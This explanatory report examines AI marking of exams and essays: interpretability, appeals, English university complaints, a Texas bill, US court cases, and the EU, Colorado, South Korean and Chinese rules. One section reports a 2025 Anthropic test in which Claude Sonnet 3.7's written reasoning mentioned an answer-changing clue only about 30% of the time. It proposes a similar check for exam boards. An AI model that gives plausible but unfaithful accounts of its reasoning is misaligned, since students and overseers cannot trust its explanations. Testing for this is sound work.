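Another approach is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study the model's internal workings. LLMs seem to spread a concept such as photosynthesis across many artificial neurons, and researchers can identify some of these patterns. An exam board could in principle use them to check whether a mark depended on something irrelevant, such as the answer's length. Morley and Walland think this would be a step forward. As of June 2025, though, the method gave only a partial picture and required a lot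 of computing power. It also required access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which a school renting a commercial model normally doesn't have.

### When the model writes its own explanation

The easiest way to get a reason for a mark is to ask the model. The reply will probably be fluent and refer to the mark scheme, but Morley and Walland see no grounds to expect it to be accurate, because training teaches the model to produce coherent text, which need not be true. They add that a believable but false explanation may lead people to trust the software too much.

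Anthropic tested a related problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that writes out reasoning steps before it answers. The researchers asked it the same questions with and without a clue, and when the clue changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On one set of questions, the reasoning mentioned the clue only about 30% of the time. The figure is weak evidence about current models, since that one is now old, but an exam board could easily copy the test. It could add a note to some files saying that an earlier examiner gave the essay 14, then check whether the mark changes and whether the explanation mentions the note.

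An inaccurate account of how the software reached a mark can still be useful in an appeal. A student who got 11 may want to know what caused the software to produce that number, but her appeal depends on whether 11 is the right mark under the mark scheme. If the explanation says that her essay ignores objections, and her third paragraph answers one, she can point to a definite mistake. The explanation can also provide a defensible reason for the mark, however the model produced it, but only if a person reads the essay and agrees that it ignores objections.

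Critics of a ban point out that examiners can't fully explain their marks either. Morley and Walland still trust an examiner's reasons much more than an automated system's, partly because examiners annotate scripts and may have to justify a mark to a team leader.

### What an upheld appeal means for everyone else

On 13 January 2026, Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, repeated to MPs Ofqual's view that AI was not yet ready to be the sole marker (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation*, 2026). Discussing appeals and the reasons for marks, he said that a student in a high-stakes exam should be able to ask why an examiner gave a certain mark, which is difficult when the marking took place in "an impenetrable black box".

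Bauckham also called it a principle of natural justice that a student who thinks a grade is wrong can have "a different human being" look at the work. If that person decided the software was wrong, Bauckham asked, would all the other candidates marked by the same algorithms also have wrong marks, even if they had not asked for a review?

When an appeal changes an automated mark, the exam board could often find out whether other candidates were affected. One changed mark doesn't prove a fault, because two examiners often differ by a mark. But if the reviewer finds something specific, such as a zero for a correct answer in unusual words, the board can search for similar answers and have people mark them. If a mark looks wrong and nobody can identify the reason, the board won't know what to search for, but marking a random sample of unchallenged scripts would at least show how common such marks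 are. The rules should state in advance when an upheld appeal triggers a wider check, because a board has a financial reason to treat each case as isolated.

Running the software again can't replace a person's review on appeal, because an engine that always gives the same essay the same mark will repeat any mistake, and an LLM may change its mark by chance.

### Academic judgement at English universities

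The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews university students' complaints in England and Wales, but under the Higher Education Act 2004 it cannot consider a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". A student can complain that her university broke its own marking procedure, but she can't ask the OIA to decide that her essay deserved a First. The courts take much the same approach.

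In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (October 2026), Jim Dickinson argues that universities could lose this protection if AI does the marking. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and says a decision does not qualify merely because an academic made it. Dickinson infers that the protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. The OIA can investigate whether anyone did so, because that is a question of fact.

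In an OIA case from July 2025, an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to the result of an AI-detection tool. Dickinson notes that the marker's account will be different once AI is officially part of marking. An academic's signature may not be enough, because the university saves time only if the academic doesn't redo the thinking, in which case the mark is hardly the academic's own judgement.

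The argument is plausible, but the consequences may be milder than the article's title suggests. If the OIA found that no academic had formed a view of the essay, the obvious remedy would be to have an academic mark it. Neither the OIA nor a court would need to decide what mark the essay deserved, and the new mark might be no higher. A university could avoid most of the risk by having an academic record a mark before seeing the software's.

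### A Texas bill on notice and free rescoring

Texas bill HB 4390, *An Act relating to parental rights regarding the use of machine grading*, would have required the state to tell parents in writing if software had scored their child's written answer. If the child failed the test, the parents could have requested a free rescore without any machine grading. The bill would have applied from the 2025–26 school year.

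The bill never got out of committee. BillTrack50 lists its referral there as the last recorded action, and ATPE's *Texas House has busy week as deadlines pass to hear House bills* explains that House bills still in committee after 12 May 2025 were probably dead. The bill's failure is weak evidence about its merits, since legislators passed only 1,231 of the 9,082 bills filed that session, according to the Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops' *89th FULL Sine Die Report* (2025).

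Texas has since made rescoring automatic on some tests for students one point short of the next level. HB 4390 would have done less for those students, because their parents would have had to ask. But it covered every student who failed, including one whom the software had scored ten points too low, and the automatic rule does not help such a student. The bill would also have ended the $50 risk for the families of students who failed. Its notice to parents would have been less useful. Software scores nearly every answer in English, so almost all parents would have received the same letter, which would not have had to explain their child's score.

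### American courts and graduation tests

American students have also challenged tests under the Constitution, which forbids a state to take someone's property without due process of law. In *Debra P. v. Turlington*, students sued over a literacy test that Florida required for a standard diploma. After three attempts, about 20% of Black students in their final year had not passed, compared with about 2% of white students. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that students who had met the other requirements had a property interest in their diplomas. It found that Florida had given too little notice of the test, and it required the state to show that the test covered what schools actually taught. Florida later did so, and the courts let it withhold diplomas starting in 1983.

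In *GI Forum v. Texas Education Agency* (2000), a federal trial court upheld a Texas graduation test even though Black and Hispanic students failed it more often. The court accepted that the test measured what schools taught, and it let the state's cut score stand. It also gave weight to students having at least eight chances to pass and extra teaching if they failed.

Neither case was about AI marking, but a state that introduced it would probably have to give students fair warning. The state might also struggle to defend an engine that rewarded something schools had never taught. An occasional wrong mark would probably not be enough to win a case, because the Texas court tolerated an imperfect test that students could retake. University applicants are in a weaker position than students about to graduate, because they are asking for a place they have never had.

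A 2017 case about teachers is closer to the problem of secret marking. Houston's school district used a company's confidential formula to rate teachers on their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with poor ratings. A federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The case was settled, so it set no firm rule, but a student denied a diploma because of a score from proprietary essay-marking software could make a similar argument.

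### What the EU AI Act covers

The courts act after something has gone wrong, whereas the EU AI Act sets duties in advance. Annex III of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists four uses in education that make an AI system high-risk:

1. determining access or admission to educational institutions, or assigning people to them;
2. evaluating learning outcomes, including when those outcomes steer a person's learning;
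3. assessing the level of education that someone will receive or be able to access;
4. monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

The Act permits all four uses under conditions, but it bans software that infers students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators were therefore willing to prohibit a use of AI in education when they thought it necessary.

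The first three uses seem to cover promotion, pass/fail and admission. They also cover many advisory labels. The European Commission's page of examples, *Education and vocational training*, lists as high-risk a system that only proposes grades and one that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class to a teacher. Article 22 of the GDPR is easier to avoid by adding a person to the decision, because it applies only to solely automated decisions.

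Some tools used in low-stakes teaching may also be high-risk. On a plain reading, the second use includes an app that marks a school quiz and chooses the pupil's next exercise. The Commission's examples suggest a narrower reading. It counts a personalised learning assistant as high-risk because teachers also use its reports when they decide final grades. It does not count a learning companion for pupils with conditions such as dyslexia, which adapts their lessons and informs teaching but has no role in grading.

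The Commission also leaves out language apps that people use by choice and that lead to no credential. Duolingo's learning app therefore looks exempt, though this is less certain because the company invites users to show their app scores to employers. Its certified test looks covered because it is meant for admissions.

The Commission's reading comes from draft guidelines on the high-risk categories, which it published in May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the CJEU can interpret the Act with authority.

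### Four exceptions

A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four situations in which this applies. The examples in the table are the Commission's.

| Exception in Article 6(3) | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Averaging a student's grades for the year |
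| Improving work that a person has finished | Checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter | Flagging an instructor whose grading suddenly changes |
| Preparing for an assessment | Indexing and translating application documents |

The third exception fits Ofqual's preferred use of AI, checking examiners, but none of the exceptions fits an engine that marks essays. A system that calculates CEFR levels may well profile people, and systems that do so cannot use any of the exceptions. If a provider (the company that supplies the system) relies on an exception, it must document its reasons and register the system, so it can't simply call its product a preparatory tool.

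### Duties on companies and schools

According to *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider must manage risks for as long as the system is in use, train and test it on data that meets quality standards, and document it before selling it. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* also lists requirements on accuracy and human oversight. Fines for breaking most of these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

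A school or university that uses the system is a "deployer" with its own duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The people who oversee the system need competence, training and authority. The school must also tell students that it is using the system on them. Under a passage of the Act quoted by Mishcon de Reya, this notice should mention their right to an explanation. Public institutions, and private ones that provide public services, must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

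These duties concern the system as a whole and do not guarantee that a person reads any particular essay. They could still be demanding for a school that marks with a general chatbot. Someone who repurposes an AI system can become its provider under the Act, so the school might take on duties written with software companies in mind.

### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision relies on a high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's own view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A student refused a place could probably meet these conditions by arguing that the refusal affected her right to education.

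It is less clear what she would receive. A university might reply that software marked her English test at B1, below the required B2. This describes the system's role and the decision's main elements but gives her nothing to challenge. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to contest decisions effectively. By that standard, the university would have to say which parts of her writing fell short. An AlgoSoc article expresses doubt that Article 86 will have much practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains a similar right.

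The right also applies only against the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. When a university buys scores from a test company, the university makes the decision but the company may be the only deployer, and the wording does not clearly cover this arrangement. In SCHUFA, the CJEU closed a comparable gap under the GDPR, but it has not yet had to decide whether the same reasoning applies here.

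Article 86 doesn't entitle the student to a new mark. She can complain to a national authority, but she would need to use the GDPR, national law or the university's own appeals procedure to get a fresh human judgement.

### The delay to December 2027

The EU has postponed most of these duties. The high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

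The right to an explanation may already apply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the delay covers only parts of Chapter III. The right is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX and has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the ones delayed. A student turned down this autumn could try to rely on the right but might not succeed.

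If a system was on the market or in use before the new date, the rules apply only once someone significantly changes its design. A private university could therefore use an essay-scoring engine from 2027 for years without the rules applying, and would have a reason not to redesign it even if a redesign would make it fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

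### Colorado, South Korea and China

On 14 May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which resembled the EU's, with a less demanding law before the Act took effect. The Act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, including those in education, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026). A person who gets an adverse result is entitled to an explanation and can ask what data the tool used. She can also request meaningful human review, as Mondaq reports, which is more than the EU AI Act offers her.

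Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $20,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

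South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It names the evaluation of pupils, from nursery to secondary school, as a "high-impact" use of AI. University admission isn't named, but it might come under a broader category of judgements that seriously affect a person's rights, such as hiring and lending. Companies must manage risks, arrange human supervision and, as far as technically possible, be able to explain the main criteria behind a result, a qualification that could excuse them from explaining much of how a neural network reached its result. The law also requires companies to notify the "user" of the system, who may be the school rather than the pupil.

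China's education ministry issued guidance on generative AI in primary and secondary schools in 2025. The ministry treats the technology as an aid that must not take over the teacher's role, and tells schools not to let primary pupils use open-ended tools on their own. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is probably more useful to a student refused a place. Under that law, someone can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on her, and can refuse such a decision if it was made by automated means alone.

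| Law | Notice | Reason | Fresh human judgement | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | No | Most education duties start in December 2027 |
| Colorado | Yes | Yes, after an adverse result | On request | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | To the user of the system | As far as technically possible | No individual right to a new mark | In force, with fines on hold |
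| Texas HB 4390 | Yes | No | On request, after a fail | Never passed |

### Conditions or a ban

Banning automated systems from being the only marker prevents some problems that conditions on their use can only manage. Under a ban, exam boards don't have to explain a neural network's mark to a student, and an upheld appeal doesn't cast doubt on the marks of every other script. But boards have to keep paying people to mark everything, and students lose the faster results that New Zealand achieved. A ban also doesn't make human examiners more consistent.

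Conditions let an organisation use software once it has good evidence, and they can cover advisory labels, which a ban on marking by software alone does not. Their weakness is that many of the protections apply only after a student complains. Suppose 10,000 students take an exam and software fails 1,500 of them, including 200 who deserve to pass. One in five failed students asks for a review, and this rate is the same whether or not the mark was wrong. A reviewer takes ten minutes per script and would pass 80% of the wrongly failed students who ask for a review.

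| Rule | Scripts that people mark | Hours | Students still wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks, with human review on request | 300 | 50 | 168 |
| Software marks, and a person marks every fail | 1,500 | 250 | 40 |
| People mark everything, with no reviews | 10,000 | 1,667 | 200, if examiners wrongly fail as many as the software does |

The right to ask for a review helps only 32 of the 200 students, mainly because most of them never ask. In practice, those who do ask may come mostly from families who know how appeals work. Having a person mark every fail corrects far more errors than waiting for requests. In this example, it also leaves fewer students wrongly failed than a ban does, with about a seventh of the work. However, a generous reviewer will also pass some students who deserved to fail. A board with only human markers could add the same reviews and get a similar benefit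 with another 250 hours of work.

A ban is easier to enforce against large organisations. Ofqual already supervises England's exam boards closely, and it told MPs that it had taken 26 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2025. It can find out whether a board lets software mark alone by asking who marked the scripts. An authority needs specialists and a lot of the company's cooperation to judge whether an engine's training data was good enough or whether its overseers were competent. The authorities that enforce the EU AI Act will have to make these judgements for credit scoring, recruitment and policing as well as education.

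Neither a ban nor conditions on use would do much about a teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot at home and copies out the mark. Either would make this a breach of the rules, but somebody would still have to find out. A school could ask teachers to keep their notes on borderline scripts, which would also give students a reason for their marks.
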